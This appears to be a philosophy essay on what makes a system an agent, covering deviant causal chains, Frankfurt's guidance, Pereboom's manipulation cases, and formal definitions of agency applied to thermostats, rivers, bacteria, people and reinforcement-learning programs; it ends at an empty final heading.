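A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. The thought unnerves him so badly that his fingers open, and the other man falls. Donald Davidson, who published this example in 1973, took it to show that a person's beliefs and desires can cause the very movement they give him a reason to make, without his having done anything intentionally. On the usual view, the climber doesn't act at all.

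The climber example is as much a problem for the informational definition as for Davidson's own theory. Without his wish, the climber would stay calm and hold on. If an experimenter could set the wish to "present" or "absent" equally often, 1 bit of information would flow from the wish to the climber's hand, and then to the man on the rope. The climber therefore meets the bare schema for agency.

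Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The chain can also go wrong later, as in a case of Roderick Chisholm's retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A nephew driving to his uncle's house to kill him for the inheritance accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew didn't kill his uncle intentionally, but he was driving, so he is clearly an agent. The climber's chain goes wrong between his mental states and the first movement of his body, so he doesn't act at all.

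Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out the right kind of causation, and came to regard his theory as stating only necessary conditions for agency. Alvin Goldman thought this was a task for empirical science. Most later defenders of the theory have accepted that they need to spell it out themselves.

### Guidance by feedback

The climber's wish starts the movement and then plays no further part in it. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, calls this a "ballistic" role, and reports that most defenders of the standard theory now require an intention to guide and sustain the movement as well. Harry Frankfurt went further in 1978, arguing that a movement is purposive because some mechanism is ready to compensate if anything interferes, whatever the movement's history. He contrasted a spider walking with a spider whose legs a boy moves in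 the same pattern by pulling strings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the walking spider as directly controlling the movements of its legs.

The nervous climber fails Frankfurt's test. If his glove had snagged on the rope, his fingers would have stayed caught, whereas a man who meant to drop his companion would have shaken the glove free or reached for a knife.

A measure of influence over time can express this difference if it uses interventions. Suppose that a hand can end up open or closed, that an intention selects each position equally often, and that an experimenter reverses one movement in ten after it has begun. If nothing corrects the hand, the intention and the final position share 0.53 bits of information, and they would share none if the experimenter reversed half the movements. If the system detects and undoes every reversal, they share 1 bit however often the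 experimenter interferes.

Without interference, both hands score 1 bit, so watching undisturbed movements won't reveal which one the system guides. Similarly, Frankfurt describes a driver who coasts downhill, happy with his speed and direction, and never touches the pedals. The driver is still in control of the car because he would brake if he had to.

An experimenter can also change the intention halfway through, or could even set it afresh at every step and add up what each setting contributes, as directed information does for observed signals. In a ballistic movement, only the first step contributes. A climber who is lowering a rope on purpose can change his mind and tighten his grip, so later steps contribute too. This second test isn't enough by itself. If a climber's nervousness lasted exactly as long as his wish, his grip would return whenever the wish passed. He would then pass this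 test without acting, though he would still fail the one with the snagged glove.

Some actions, such as snapping one's fingers, are too quick to correct once they have begun, but one can still check how closely the movement fits the plan. If someone might use either hand, snap loudly or softly, and snap now or on the next beat, her plan has eight equally likely versions and can pass 3 bits to the movement. The unnerved climber's fingers open the same way whether he had imagined letting go slowly or fast, so only one bit, whether to let go, reaches the movement.

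A guidance requirement therefore excludes the climber, and the informational definition can adopt it. Frankfurt's *The Problem of Action* has inspired attempts to do without mental causes. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* presents guidance as an alternative to causal theories, while *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) criticizes the existing versions and supports Elizabeth Anscombe's approach, on which actions and mere movements differ inherently. The informational definition doesn't need beliefs and desires either, but feedback is a causal process, so under this definition guidance is a further condition on causes and can't replace them.

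Di Nucci argues that Frankfurt's case against the alternatives condition works only if Frankfurt's own guidance account of action is wrong. For instance, the judge with the surgeon's device in his head can't make the corrections that guidance seems to require. If we assume, as before, that the device stays idle, the judge has guidance again, but we still have to say which mechanisms belong to him.

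The bigger problem is that feedback is everywhere in the body. The reflex that steadies the pulse compensates for disturbances, and pupils widen when the light fades. Frankfurt knew this, and answered that the agent guides an action, whereas only a mechanism inside the person guides the pupils. That distinction is surely right, but it uses the word "agent", which the definition was supposed to explain.

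### The disappearing agent

David Velleman argued in 1992 that nothing in the standard theory plays the agent's role. A desire and a belief cause an intention, the intention causes a movement, and the person is merely where this happens. She can also disown any of these states, as an addict might when he reaches for a drug because of a desire he wishes he didn't have. In Velleman's view, the states that cause an action don't "add up to the agent's being involved". He looked for a state that nobody could disown and chose the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Michael Bratman preferred a person's long-term policies about which desires to treat as reasons, because they help to make her the same agent over time.

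Alfred Mele replied that a desire can't be the agent, because agents deliberate and decide, and desires don't. In his view, the agent is the human being. He also thought "shrinking agent" would be a better name for Velleman's problem, since someone who acts halfheartedly still takes part, though badly. Mele's reply answers the case of the addict, but it doesn't distinguish Ana's hand from her heart, because both are parts of the human being. *Agency and Alienation* rejects both the search for something within a person that is the agent and the standard causal story. It recommends looking at the agent's place in her world instead.

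Derk Pereboom aims his version of the complaint at libertarians who think that undetermined mental events cause free decisions. Drawing on the luck objection, he argues that nothing about the agent settles such a decision. In a deterministic world, earlier events settle decisions, so his version doesn't threaten the informational definition there. Rigato's extension of the complaint, in *Agent-Causation and supervenience*, does threaten it. She argues that if an agent's abilities reduce to those of her parts, the agent is only the location of events that neurons and molecules cause.

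One reply is that the agent is an organized whole. Rigato borrows Alicia Juarrero's distinction between an aggregate, such as a heap of sand, whose parts have the same properties in or out of it, and a system, such as a living cell, whose parts depend on their context. If Ana is a system, the guidance of her hand can belong to her as a whole even though neurons carry it out.

Rigato thinks that an agent needs more than this, because the weather is a system too. She wants powers that don't derive from the parts, so she gives up the principle that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. On her theory, an "emergent self", which she describes as an emergent part of the organism, moves the body. This leaves her open to Mele's objection to Velleman, since a part of Ana isn't Ana. It also isn't clear why derived powers should be inferior. Rigato remarks that nobody minds if a cannonball's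 solidity and mass come entirely from its particles. Since the cannonball still knocks down the wall, anyone who denies that Ana lights the fire, on the grounds that her neurons supply the power, needs a reason to treat her differently. The usual reason is the exclusion argument.

Pointing to the organized whole is therefore a good answer to the charge that no agent is left, but it doesn't distinguish the whole's actions from its other processes. Ana's heart is at least as well integrated into her body as her hand is. A better clue may be how much of what she knows can redirect a process. The smell of gas, a shout from the next room or the memory that the chimney is blocked would each stop her from striking the match, in a way that suits her goals. Fear and exercise change her pulse, but knowing that the chimney is blocked doesn't make her heart beat in a way that helps her deal with it.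 In principle, one could test this by changing what she knows one item at a time, though nobody has proposed a threshold at which a bodily process becomes an action.

### Tracing causes back inside a simulated brain

The other reply is to measure how much of the causal chain lies inside the system. Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) did this in *When is an action caused from within?* for simulated creatures called animats. An animat moves left or right along the bottom of a grid while a block falls towards it, and it has to catch blocks of some sizes and avoid others. Its brain is deterministic and has up to eight on-off nodes: two sensors, two motors and four hidden nodes.

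Animats evolved under three conditions. In the baseline, they had two sensors and had to catch blocks one unit wide and avoid blocks three units wide. In the second condition, they had the same task but only one sensor. In the third, they had both sensors but had to catch blocks one or four units wide and avoid blocks two or three units wide. Each condition started with 50 populations of 100 animats and ran for 30,000 generations. The two harder conditions require more memory because a single sensor reading gives an animat less information about whether to catch or avoid a block.

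To find the cause of a motor state *y*, the researchers looked for the earlier state *x* of some group of nodes with the highest causal strength,

α = log₂ [p(x | y) / p_cut(x | y)].

The denominator is the same probability after cutting the link between *x* and *y* where the cut makes the least difference. In one move to the right, the left motor was off because a sensor and a hidden node were both on. The strength of this cause was 1.415 bits, which means that the earlier state was about 2.7 times as probable with the link intact as with it cut. A sensor and two hidden nodes caused the right motor to be on, with a strength of 0.415 bits, and the same three nodes caused the joint state of the two motors, with another 0.415 bits. Juel and colleagues divided each figure equally among the nodes involved, so hidden nodes accounted for about 1.26 of the 2.25 bits, or 56%. They then traced the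 causes of those causes back up to 15 steps, or until only sensors remained.

Animats with one sensor relied more on their hidden nodes, both for the immediate causes of their movements and for earlier ones. In the harder task with two sensors, the hidden nodes' share was about the same as in the baseline, but more nodes took part in the immediate causes. Both harder conditions produced longer and more varied causal chains inside the animat. The one-sensor results come from only the 11 of 50 populations that learned to handle at least 80% of the blocks, compared with 49 in the baseline and 48 in the harder task. The analysis also showed that the same animat could make the same movement at two times from different causes, which a wiring diagram alone wouldn't reveal.

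Juel and colleagues suggest that the share of causes inside a system may indicate its autonomy. This share is an unreliable test of action, because it can be high when a person isn't acting and low when they are. Nearly everything that makes the climber's fingers open happens inside him, and the same is true of a person having a seizure. Someone who catches a cup as it falls off a table is acting, though what she sees drives almost every detail of the movement. The share also depends on how far back one looks. Over a tenth of a second, most of the causes of Ana's movements are in her body, but over fifty years all of them lead outside it. Juel and colleagues leave open whether a cause of a cause is itself a cause, and they take the animat's borders as given.

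In *A macro agent and its actions*, Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020) try to calculate an agent's borders. They use integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi developed as a theory of consciousness. Its main quantity, Φ, measures how much more a system constrains its own past and future states than its parts do. The agent's borders enclose the set of elements with the most Φ. Their example is an animat that handles 97.7% of its blocks correctly. It can be described on a large scale as seven nodes or on a small scale as 72 logic gates, which update four times for every update of the nodes. Φ is higher on the large scale. The gates account for parts of each action, but the whole action, as a joint state of both motors, has a cause only among the nodes. This gives some numerical support to the idea that the organized whole acts.

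The placement of the borders is less satisfactory. The sensors receive nothing from the other nodes and the motors send nothing back, so the integrated whole contains only the three hidden nodes. By the same reasoning, an agent might not include its own hands. Φ is also zero for any network without loops, even one that behaves exactly like a network with them. Two systems could then respond to information identically, corrections included, and only one would be an agent.

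### A second law inside the system

In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) look for a mechanism that starts actions, rather than for a share of the actions' causes. They begin with a system in which physical quantities *x* fix some large-scale features *X*, as neural activity is supposed to fix mental states. They argue that writing *X* into the law for *x* doesn't give *X* any influence of its own, because one can always replace *X* with the physical quantities that fix it.

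Their way out is to let the large-scale features be functions, and to add a code *c* that specifies an equation these functions should satisfy. The difference between the two sides of the equation is an error, and feedback adjusts *x* to reduce it. The model has two laws, where *v* and *w* stand for whatever else matters:

x(t+1), v(t+1) = p(x(t), v(t), error(t))

c(T+1), w(T+1) = P(c(T), w(T)).

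Suppose one function adds *x* to a number and another multiplies a number by *y*, with *x* = 2 and *y* = 3. The code requires the two functions to give the same result in either order. Multiplying a number *d* first and then adding gives 3*d* + 2, while adding first gives 3*d* + 6, so the error is −4. Feedback might reduce *y* to 1, so that the error becomes 0 and the system stops moving. If the code then changes to require that adding twice have the same effect as multiplying, the error becomes 4 and the system starts moving again, though nothing outside it has changed. Ohmura and colleagues identify the law *P*, which changes the code, with the "I" that starts an action.

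The model rightly doesn't count the climber's causal chain as an action, because his fingers don't open in order to reduce an error that his current goal defines. The model also combines guidance with an origin inside the system, which the animat study kept separate. Since one can change the code without directly changing *x*, the model avoids the usual difficulty of intervening on a mental state while leaving its physical basis unchanged.

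But the code must be stored in something physical. If *x* includes the state of that memory, the substitution Ohmura and colleagues used against ordinary large-scale features also works against the code, and a single physical law covers everything. The independence of the "I" then comes from a choice about which variables to put on the lower level. Very simple machines also seem to fit the model. A heating system might keep the bedroom as warm as the hall by day and as cool as the cellar by night. The room temperatures are large-scale features, the rule that two of them should match is the equation, and the clock that changes the rule would be the system's "I". A clock obviously doesn't determine meaningful goals for itself, and Ohmura and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't fully clear how a system does so.

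They also warn against confusing information with causation, and object that statistical measures don't reveal mechanisms. This is a fair criticism of mutual information, but it has less force against a definition that uses interventions. Their demand for a mechanism is still reasonable, since the climber example shows that influence without the right mechanism isn't enough.

### Professor Plum and the neuroscientists

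Pereboom's other argument concerns manipulation. In each of four cases, Professor Plum murders Ms. White for selfish reasons, and something beyond his control determines that he will:

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate. This makes his reasoning more self-interested, which ensures that he decides to kill White. Otherwise he wouldn't have.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him from the start to reason selfishly much of the time.
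3. Strict training at home and in his community made him reason that way.
4. Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic world.

In all four cases, Plum meets the conditions that various compatibilists have offered for free and responsible action. The killing is in character, he wants to have the desire that moves him, he responds to reasons, and he can understand moral reasons and regulate his behaviour by them. Pereboom expects everyone to agree that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible, so Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either. Pereboom adds that control by other people can't be what removes Plum's responsibility in Case 1, because Plum still wouldn't be responsible if a machine that nobody designed had done the same to him.

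Pereboom's argument is about responsibility. He intends Plum to be acting in every case, and says that Plum's states keep the dependencies "characteristic of genuine agency". So a defender of the informational definition could accept the argument's conclusion without changing the definition.

Under this definition, Plum acts in Cases 2, 3 and 4, as Pereboom also holds. His reasons make a difference to what he does, and he guides the murder through to the end. Who put the reasons there doesn't matter, just as it didn't matter that the person in Ludwig's example, who came into existence five minutes ago, had no history. If someone implanted in Ana a wish to learn the cello, and she found a teacher, rented an instrument and practised every evening, these would all be her actions.

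Buckareff argues that Case 1 is different because Plum doesn't act in it at all. He relies on Christopher Peacocke's example of a neurophysiologist who reads a man's intentions from his brain and decides to produce exactly the nerve impulses needed to carry them out. The man's intention leads to the matching movement, but only through the neurophysiologist's decision, and philosophers widely agree that the movement isn't the man's action. Similarly, Plum intends to make up his mind about White, but the neuroscientists make it up for him. Buckareff requires an agent to guide the process from an intention to its execution, and says that the neuroscientists guide it in Case 1. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the process is deterministic, and Plum would be no more of an agent if the button only made the murder likely.

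If Buckareff is right, Pereboom's series fails at the first step, because the reason Plum isn't responsible in Case 1 doesn't apply in Case 4. Pereboom anticipates an objection like this and points out that hearing that the home team has lost can make a person more selfish for a while without stopping him from acting. Buckareff answers that the football fan is still responding to his surroundings, and that nobody is steering him towards a particular result.

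Case 1, as Pereboom describes it, falls between the football fan and Peacocke's patient. To see which it resembles, suppose that after the button press, halfway through deliberating, Plum learns that the police are watching White's house. If the neuroscientists do nothing more and he drops the plan, his own reasons still guide him. He is then still an agent, like the fan but more strongly affected, and this is the version Pereboom needs. If the neuroscientists instead press another button to bring him back to murder, they are correcting him toward their own goal. His decision would be the same whatever he believed, so no information flows from his beliefs to his decision. Under the definition, he then isn't the one deciding, as Buckareff also holds.

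Peacocke's case is harder for the definition. While the neurophysiologist faithfully copies the man's intentions, they reach the man's limbs intact, and any correction follows the man's plan. The same is true of an implant that replaces damaged nerves, which Buckareff accepts as part of the agent. He says the difference is that the implant has no intentions of its own. A definition of agency can't rely on that answer, because applying it would require already knowing which things are agents. One can instead test whether varying the neurophysiologist's goals changes the man's movements, but this too is a matter of degree, since one could also reprogram the implant. Buckareff compares neuroscientists who have pledged always to serve Plum's goals to a reliable prosthesis, which suggests that the definition isn't far wrong in treating a completely faithful helper like one.

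Buckareff doesn't claim to have dealt with Cases 2 and 3, and admits that Pereboom could start his argument from Case 2. He also notes that someone who follows Helen Steward might accept his verdict on Case 1 and extend it to Case 4, on the grounds that in both cases something settled the outcome before Plum made up his mind. The example of the police outside White's house also helps distinguish these two cases. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature fix what Plum will do, but they don't push him back towards murder if his beliefs change. If he had learned about the police in Case 4, he might well have gone home.

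## Which systems count as agents, and whether the observer decides

Feedback separates a climber who lets go on purpose from one whose fingers open out of nervousness, but a heating controller also uses feedback to correct a room's temperature. Critics of the informational definition can pick even simpler cases. The shape of a river's bed carries information about past floods and the hardness of the rock. If someone dredges the bed, the water runs faster there and wears away different banks. The river therefore meets the bare schema for agency, because it has a state that carries information, and changing that state changes what the river does and what follows.

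In *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023) mention a river eroding its banks as an example of the sense in which agency is everywhere. Like most people who want a theory of agency, they are looking for a narrower sense. A defender of the informational definition can either accept that controllers and rivers are agents to a low degree or add a condition that excludes them.

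### A matter of degree

Treating agency as a matter of degree has good precedents in physics. Even ice contains thermal energy, which doesn't discredit the concept of thermal energy. *Agency from a causal perspective*, an Alignment Forum essay by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, treats agency this way and lists eight dimensions of it, including how many options a system has, how much influence its behaviour has, how quickly it adapts, and how coherently it pursues a goal over time. A human ranks above a fish, and a fish above a thermostat. But AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is more coherent than a human and has far fewer options. Producing a single ranking therefore requires someone to decide how much each dimension counts.

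Measuring agency on a single scale, such as bits of influence, gives a worse result. Suppose a river has 1,000 stretches, each either silted up or clear, and the state of each determines whether the field beside it floods. Setting all of them independently would convey 1,000 bits to the fields. A bacterium that can either swim straight on or tumble conveys at most 1 bit with each choice. On this scale, the river would be far more of an agent than the bacterium. Treating agency as a matter of degree therefore helps only if the scale measures the right thing, and the added conditions are proposals about what it should measure.

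### A self-maintaining individual

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), set three requirements:

- *Individuality.* The system is a network of processes. Each depends on at least one other, makes at least one other possible, and would run down in isolation. In a cell, for example, enzymes build the membrane and the membrane keeps the enzymes together. The cell needs sugar from the pond, but the sugar doesn't need the cell, so it belongs to the environment.
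- *Asymmetry.* The system changes the terms on which it and its environment interact, in a way that the environment typically doesn't.
- *Norms.* The interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system's own organisation. A cell can fail to recover from a disturbance, whereas a planet can't fail to obey gravity.

Barandiaran and colleagues doubt that statistical measures of influence can capture the asymmetry. A woman diving off a cliff and a woman falling off it move almost identically, and gravity dominates both movements. Their alternative uses three equations, where *S* is the state of the system and *E* the state of its environment:

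dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q.

The equations for *S* and *E* treat the two sides alike. *Q* is the set of conditions under which they interact, such as solid ground underfoot. The equation for Δp describes the system changing one of these conditions during some period *T*, as the diver does when she leaps. Their example of the diver and the woman who falls is a good objection to measures based on correlation, but interventions can distinguish the two cases. If an experimenter had changed the diver's mind a second earlier, she would still be standing on the cliff, but changing the other woman's mind would not have stopped her fall.

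A system must meet all three requirements at once to be an agent. A bacterium that swims towards nutrients does. A cell that takes in water by osmosis may benefit from it, but the cell isn't the source of the interaction. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the person but serve none of the person's norms. A system is thus an agent with respect to a particular interaction, so a woman with Parkinson's can be an agent when she lifts a cup but not when her hand shakes.

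The heating controller fails, because its parts don't produce one another and its owner chooses the temperature. Barandiaran and colleagues say that systems that only follow norms imposed from outside should not serve as models of agency.

This account is close to the survival-based definition, but the network might consist of patterns of brain activity or habits instead of a metabolism. It could therefore count the dying woman who writes to her sister as an agent, since she may be keeping up a way of life even though she can't prolong her life. But until someone specifies which habits form a self-sustaining network, almost any persistent behaviour might qualify. Barandiaran and colleagues also leave open how to treat reflexes, so the heartbeat is still a problem.

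In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) claims that self-maintaining systems far from equilibrium give rise to a special form of causality in which norms replace laws. The informational definition of agency doesn't require this form of causality. A bacterium that follows a norm also obeys the laws of chemistry, and an ordinary intervention on its receptors shows what its information causes.

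### A model of the surroundings

Barzegar and colleagues use a weaker condition, defining an agent as an information-processing system that models its surroundings and uses the model in later interactions. Sorting inputs into categories is enough to count as modelling. More complex agents have feedback between their models, or store past patterns and give them different weights. The most complex imagine situations they have never encountered, as Ana does when she wonders whether a fire would fill the room with smoke. The controller seems to qualify at the lowest level, because it sorts temperatures into "cold" and "warm" and runs the heater accordingly.

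The condition is meant to exclude things that merely interact, but it's unclear where the limit lies. Barzegar and colleagues say an elementary particle can't be an agent because it has no parts. They also say a single electron might be one, because it has both a position and a spin and could sort its interactions by them. They admit this is counterintuitive and discuss whether to raise the threshold.

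The river may also qualify as an agent. As it slows, it drops gravel first, then sand, then mud, and these sorted deposits steer later floods. Excluding it requires a stricter sense of "using" a model. Barzegar and colleagues say that a model represents something because an agent acts on it, but we can't use this to decide whether the river uses its deposits as a model without first knowing whether the river is an agent.

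### A policy that would change

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses what to do, if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as any valve, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

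In their example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It reaches the square it heads for with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips into the other one. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it heads left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter puts the cheese on the right only one time in ten, and the mouse learns this over many trials. Heading left now gives the better chance, and the mouse switches. It would also switch if the cheese stayed put and the ice carried it the wrong way three times in four.

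The method can also identify the mouse's goal. If the experimenter makes getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has any reason to adapt to the ice, because its position was only a means to the cheese.

This test is stricter than a test for feedback. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the controller still turns it on at "cold", and the room gets colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat is not an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same of programs trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts to a changed world but the finished policy generally doesn't.

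The condition also handles several cases that are difficult for other definitions. If the nerve signals that slow the heart made it beat faster instead, the reflex that steadies the pulse would make each disturbance worse. Ana would learn to correct her reach if she wore glasses that reversed left and right. The nervous climber's fingers would open even if that tightened the rope. The dying woman would record a message instead of writing if she heard that her sister had gone blind. The condition also fits a person who came into existence five minutes ago, because it concerns only how he would adapt and, unlike Dretske's definition, doesn't require past learning.

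Bacteria are harder to classify. A bacterium would probably keep tumbling even if tumbling stopped helping it find food, though its descendants might behave differently after many generations of natural selection. MacDermott and colleagues follow Dennett in treating evolution as a slow form of adaptation, and they count bacteria as agents. On that view, the bacterium is in much the same position as the thermostat, since the process that produced each system does most of the adapting.

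### Rules that change

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, look at how a system processes its input *I* into an output *R*. They distinguish three classes, with ε standing for random noise:

- *Class I* only scales the input: R(t) = α(t)I(t) + ε(t), where α doesn't depend on the input.
- *Class II* transforms the input by a fixed rule *T*, which may involve memory: R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t).
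- *Class III* also changes its rule in response to its own output: R(t) = T_t[I(t)] + ε(t), with T_(t+1) = G(T_t, R(t)).

Kagan and colleagues propose that an agent must belong to Class III, but not that everything in Class III is an agent. They illustrate the difference with simulated memristors, electrical components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. When an alternating voltage drives an ordinary memristor, a graph of its output against its input repeats the same loop, which shows memory under a fixed rule. When they add a mechanism that slowly adjusts the strength and offset of the input, the loop drifts and the device belongs to Class III.

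They classify thermostats inconsistently. They put a thermostat in Class I, even if it adjusts its own threshold, but list "bang-bang" thermostats, which switch fully on or off, under Class II. Class II fits their criteria better, because in Class I one can work out the input from the output, apart from noise, and one can't tell from a heater being on whether the room is at 12 degrees or 16. Either way, an ordinary thermostat falls short of Class III.

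The river meets the condition that Kagan and colleagues propose. Each flood deepens the channel, so the next rainfall produces a different flow, and the river's own output has changed the rule. This doesn't refute Kagan and colleagues, who claim only that the condition is necessary, but excluding the river would take some other criterion.

The table shows how the four conditions apply to the river and to three systems that respond to their surroundings. The bacterium is treated as Class III because its receptors become less sensitive after long stimulation.

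| Condition | Thermostat | River | Bacterium | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintains itself and acts by its own norms | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uses a model of its surroundings | Yes, a very simple one | Arguably | Yes | Yes |
| Would change its policy if its effects changed | Only together with its designers | Depends on the variables | Mostly through evolution | Yes |
| Changes its own rules of processing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

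The requirements of self-maintenance and an adaptable policy do the most to exclude unwanted cases. Self-maintenance explains why a goal belongs to the system rather than to its owner. An adaptable policy shows that the system behaves as it does because of what its behaviour leads to. A definition that required both would classify Ana's hand and the controller correctly. It would also exclude a robot that learns but doesn't maintain itself, and perhaps most bacteria. That will seem too strict to anyone who accepts the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's suggestion that beings incapable of intentional action can be genuine agents.

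### Four choices behind every verdict

Whether the bacterium counts as an agent depends on whether its ancestors and descendants are part of the system. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every judgement about agency depends on choices like this one. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' definition but separate having a goal from adapting to pursue it, which gives four components. A reference frame is a set of choices that determines how to judge each component.

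One can draw the boundary between an agent and the world in more than one place. The physicist Niels Bohr described a person holding a stick, which one can treat as part of the person or part of the world, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, when a learning program uses a many-layered neural network to process what it observes, one can draw the agent's boundary around the whole network or only its last few layers. This choice may change quantities such as the best available policy.

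A bird flapping its wings is the source of its own movement, unlike a wall that collapses under a wrecking ball. But to identify a source within a causal model, one must first choose the variables. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their own method depends on this choice. If the model leaves out a decision, the method can label the effects of that decision as decisions.

Whether a river counts as an agent can depend on which variables the model includes. Suppose the river forks, and the model has only two variables, the branch the water takes and the height at which it ends up. At first the right branch leads to lower ground, and the river takes it. An engineer then reshapes the valley so that the left branch leads lower, and the river switches to that one. It has changed its policy because its actions have different effects, so it passes the test for an agent, with low ground as its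 goal. If the model also includes the tilt of the ground at the fork, the river no longer passes, because its policy of following the tilt never changed.

An observer can attribute to any system a goal that fits what it does. For example, an observer could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Research on inferring goals from behaviour has a precise version of this problem. If every outcome is worth 0, all behaviour does equally well, so this goal is consistent with anything a system does. Ruling it out requires a further principle, such as preferring simple goals or goals that help explain the behaviour.

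One can call the controller adaptive because its output changes with its reading, or fixed because it always gives the same output for the same reading. The choice depends on which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

Abel and colleagues describe such choices as arbitrary. They also say they have no mathematical definition of a reference frame and no formal proof of their claim. Their examples show that judging whether a system is an agent requires such choices, but not that all choices are equally good. For example, the river model without the tilt leaves out a cause that anyone can measure, and it wrongly predicts that the river will avoid a branch that slopes down at first and then ends in a high hollow.

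### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's work suggests a principle for choosing between frames. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we calculate the current in the controller's relay. From the design stance, we assume the controller works as designed and predict that the heater will come on at "cold". From the intentional stance, we treat the controller as if it believes the room is cold and wants it warm, and predict that it will do whatever makes sense given that belief and desire.

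Abel and colleagues read Dennett as holding, roughly, that it is most useful to understand certain systems as agents. They suggest one could develop this into a rule that selects frames by how well they predict or explain. This rule separates Ana from the controller quite well. The controller's supposed desire adds nothing to the prediction that the heater comes on at "cold". But Ana's neighbours, who know nothing about her neurons, can predict from her desire to be warm that she will buy wood in autumn and borrow a heater if the chimney is blocked.

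Laurent Orseau and colleagues formalized a related idea in 2018 by measuring how much assuming a goal compresses a description of the system's behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that there may be too little behaviour to compress. With two readings and two outputs, the controller has only four possible policies, and 2 bits specify any of them. They also object that compression depends only on what a system actually does. The rock in the pipe behaves just as something that wanted to stop the water would, so it might count as an agent even though it would never adapt.

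Usefulness also seems to depend on the observer. A being that could calculate the path of every particle wouldn't need to ascribe desires to anyone. Dennett answers that this being would still miss a real pattern. Ana could warm herself in countless physically different ways, and only a description that mentions her desire captures what they have in common. This is similar to the argument that the message "cold", and not the exact voltage, made the difference to the heater. How well a short description predicts behaviour is a fact about that behaviour, but the observer still chooses how much accuracy to give up for a shorter description.

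### Relative but still objective

Kagan and colleagues object that frame-dependence makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". Barzegar and colleagues accept a similar consequence and call their account perspectival. On their view, an atom can be an agent if we treat it as a set of particles, but not if we treat it as a single thing. Rovelli likewise regards agency as a way of describing physical systems.

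But Kagan and colleagues' own classes depend on a frame. Suppose a controller raises its threshold by 0.1 degrees each time it turns the heater on. The controller belongs to Class III if the threshold is part of its rule, because the rule then changes. It belongs to Class II if the threshold is a number in its memory, because it then always follows the same rule, which is to compare the reading with the number, switch the heater accordingly and add 0.1 whenever the heater comes on. An observer can redescribe any Class III system this way by treating whatever changes as part of its memory. This includes the adaptive memristor, because its adjustments follow fixed equations.

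Barandiaran and colleagues offer a different argument against letting an observer draw the boundary. An observer is also an agent, so if every agent needed another observer to draw its boundary, the explanation would never end. Some systems must therefore mark themselves off from their surroundings. This is a good argument against the idea that agents exist only because someone regards them as agents. It is weaker against Abel and colleagues, because a frame is a set of variables and standards, and a system can meet those standards even if no one chose them.

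Their own criterion of mutual dependence doesn't completely fix the agent's boundary either. In a cold country, Ana may need her heater to stay alive, and the heater may need Ana to repair it. Barandiaran and colleagues ask, without answering, whether parts of the environment that constantly depend on an agent count as part of it. They also concede that the modeller often decides whether to count an effect as a change in the terms of an interaction or as part of the interaction itself.

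There may be a middle position in which agency is like velocity, which depends on a frame of reference but is still objective. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30, her velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the carriage and 31 relative to the track, and an observer can be wrong about either.

People can also make mistakes of this kind about agency. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learning program in which a "critic" predicts the reward for each action and an "actor" uses those predictions to choose what to do. In a detailed model there are two agents, since the actor follows the predictions and the critic tries to make them accurate. In a coarser model there is one agent that seeks reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both models but reject a third, which treats only the critic as an agent, because it wrongly implies that the program isn't trying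 to influence its surroundings or its reward.

Measures of agency, however, are harder to convert between descriptions of a system than velocities are between frames. Adding 30 converts the passenger's velocity from one frame to the other, and if another passenger walks towards the back at 1 metre per second, the two velocities differ by 2 in both frames. Measures of influence follow only some rules of this kind. For example, merging several values of a variable into one can lower its mutual information with another variable but never raise it. No general rule converts a figure for the controller into a figure for the controller and the room together.

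Comparing frames can still reveal a difference between systems that doesn't depend on any one frame. Adding one variable, the tilt of the ground, made the river's apparent policy a fixed response. Suppose Ana's chimney is blocked, a neighbour tells her, and she puts on a coat instead of lighting a fire. If one adds the neighbour's warning as a variable, her behaviour also looks like a fixed response to a present cause. But she would stop heeding his warnings if she learned that he was a liar, whereas the river always follows the tilt. To make her behaviour look completely fixed, one would also have to add her evidence about the neighbour, her reasons for trusting that evidence, and so on. If determinism is true, this list ends somewhere, but it is much longer than the river's. Its exact length depends on how one divides her evidence into variables, so the comparison can distinguish Ana from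 a river but probably not one bacterium from another.

### Letting a measure draw the boundary

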